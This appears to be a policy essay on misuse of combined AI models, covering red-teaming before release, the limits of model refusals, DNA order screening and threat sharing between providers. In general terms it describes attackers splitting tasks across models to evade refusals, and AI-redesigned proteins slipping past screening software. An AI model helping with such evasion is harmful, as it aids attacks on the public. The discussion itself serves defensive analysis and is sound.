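A test that requires regulators to name the combination will miss the ones nobody has thought of. Letting regulators restrict models because of unknown combinations would bring back the problem with the mosaic argument, so it is better to search more widely for combinations before release. AI models could help with the search. In the hacking experiment by Jones and colleagues, a weak model worked out how to divide each task. A developer could set up an isolated environment, give an agent the new model and a catalogue of public tools, and see which test tasks it can now complete.

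Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to provide early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They don't think red-teaming can show whether a model is open to misuse, because in their view every model is. They add that a developer may not search very hard for dangerous uses, because if it finds one it can't prevent, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that people can use for attacks.

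This is a strong argument for paying outsiders to search, especially for combinations, where one developer may be unable to fix the problem. Outsiders can have biases too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that until 2024 much of the evidence about biological risks from language models came from groups that depended on a few funders. A regulator should therefore use several evaluators with different funders. They will still miss some combinations, so some of the protection has to work even if nobody knows which models an attacker used.

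### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it. Their clearest example is a phishing email, which may look like any other urgent message from a company, with the harmful part on the web page it links to. The model that writes the email has no access to that page, so the only way to ensure that it never helps with phishing is to stop it from writing emails.

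The same reasoning explains why refusals fail against many combinations, such as the pairs in the coding experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Engineers in other fields already judge safety in context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits, whereas developers of general AI models mostly test for dangers that aren't specific to one application. Scale AI, a company that tests AI systems, wants developers to test complete products, including their tools and users. It likens giving a model access to tools to mixing household cleaners that are safe separately but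 dangerous together. This is good advice for a company that builds the product, but an attacker's combination has no such company behind it, and the attacker chooses the context after the release.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of these points but objects to ruling out model-level measures. Some dangers call for changes to the model, and others for changes to the product or the place where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions themselves. They think models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, for example, because such images are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

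For combinations, their argument is much stronger against relying on refusals than against restricting releases. A model may be unable to recognise its part in an attack, but keeping it from attackers can still prevent the attack if they have no substitute. Their biological example is also less reassuring than it was in 2024. They argued that the information was already online and that the practical work was the hard part. Agents that run design software do much more than find information, although the practical work is still a serious obstacle.

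### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA screening fits Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation well, though they don't discuss it. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. It can refuse a suspicious order without knowing which models helped design it. Screening could therefore stop an attack that used a combination of models nobody had named, while leaving the protein tool available to honest biologists.

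But the protein tool might weaken this defence, because a newly designed protein may not resemble anything on the list. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software didn't reliably detect dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Updates to the software greatly improved detection. The team didn't make the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been harmful.

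Comparing design scores would miss this danger. Suppose the old and new tools are equally good at designing proteins, but screening software flags 95% of the relevant designs from the old tool and only 60% from the new one. Out of every 100 such designs, 40 would then pass instead of 5. The regulator should therefore test the screening software as well, with trusted specialists handling any sensitive designs. If the software misses too many of the new tool's designs, the group could delay publication only until the screening companies have updated their software.

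Voluntary screening leaves gaps because it protects the public only if suppliers take part. A supplier that checks its customers carefully pays for staff and loses time, so a less careful competitor can charge lower prices. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove that advantage. Screening also does nothing about harm that needs no DNA, such as a cyberattack. The nearest equivalent for cyberattacks is fixing vulnerable software before attackers reach it.

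### Sharing information between AI providers

Companies that host models could also tell each other about attackers. Anthropic's public report has already helped OpenAI recognise one, and a private channel could work faster. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

Developers could share two kinds of information. The first is evidence about attackers, such as the malicious software or fake websites they use. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to recognise misuse afterwards than to build a model that refuses it, because an analyst can study hundreds of requests from an account and sometimes the attack itself. They would require anyone who hosts a model, including an open model, to monitor and report misuse.

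Developers could also share test results. A developer that finds a dangerous pairing could warn the other developer privately and give it time to respond before publishing, as security researchers often do with software flaws. This would help most when at least one of the models is hosted, because its developer can still change the safeguards or restrict access.

Sharing evidence about attackers works less well when part of the attack runs on a private computer. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, find that providers have limited ability to link requests to one person, and that stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy somewhat for honest users. Companies that exchange lists of suspected attackers could also shut an innocent customer out of several services at once, so they would need an appeals process.

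Defences outside the model also shift the cost of AI misuse onto others. DNA suppliers have to update their screening when someone releases a better design tool, and software companies have to fix flaws faster when someone releases a better hacking model. Narayanan and Kapoor believe developers should bear some of these costs because they profit from the beneficial uses, but see no legal tool that would make developers pay.
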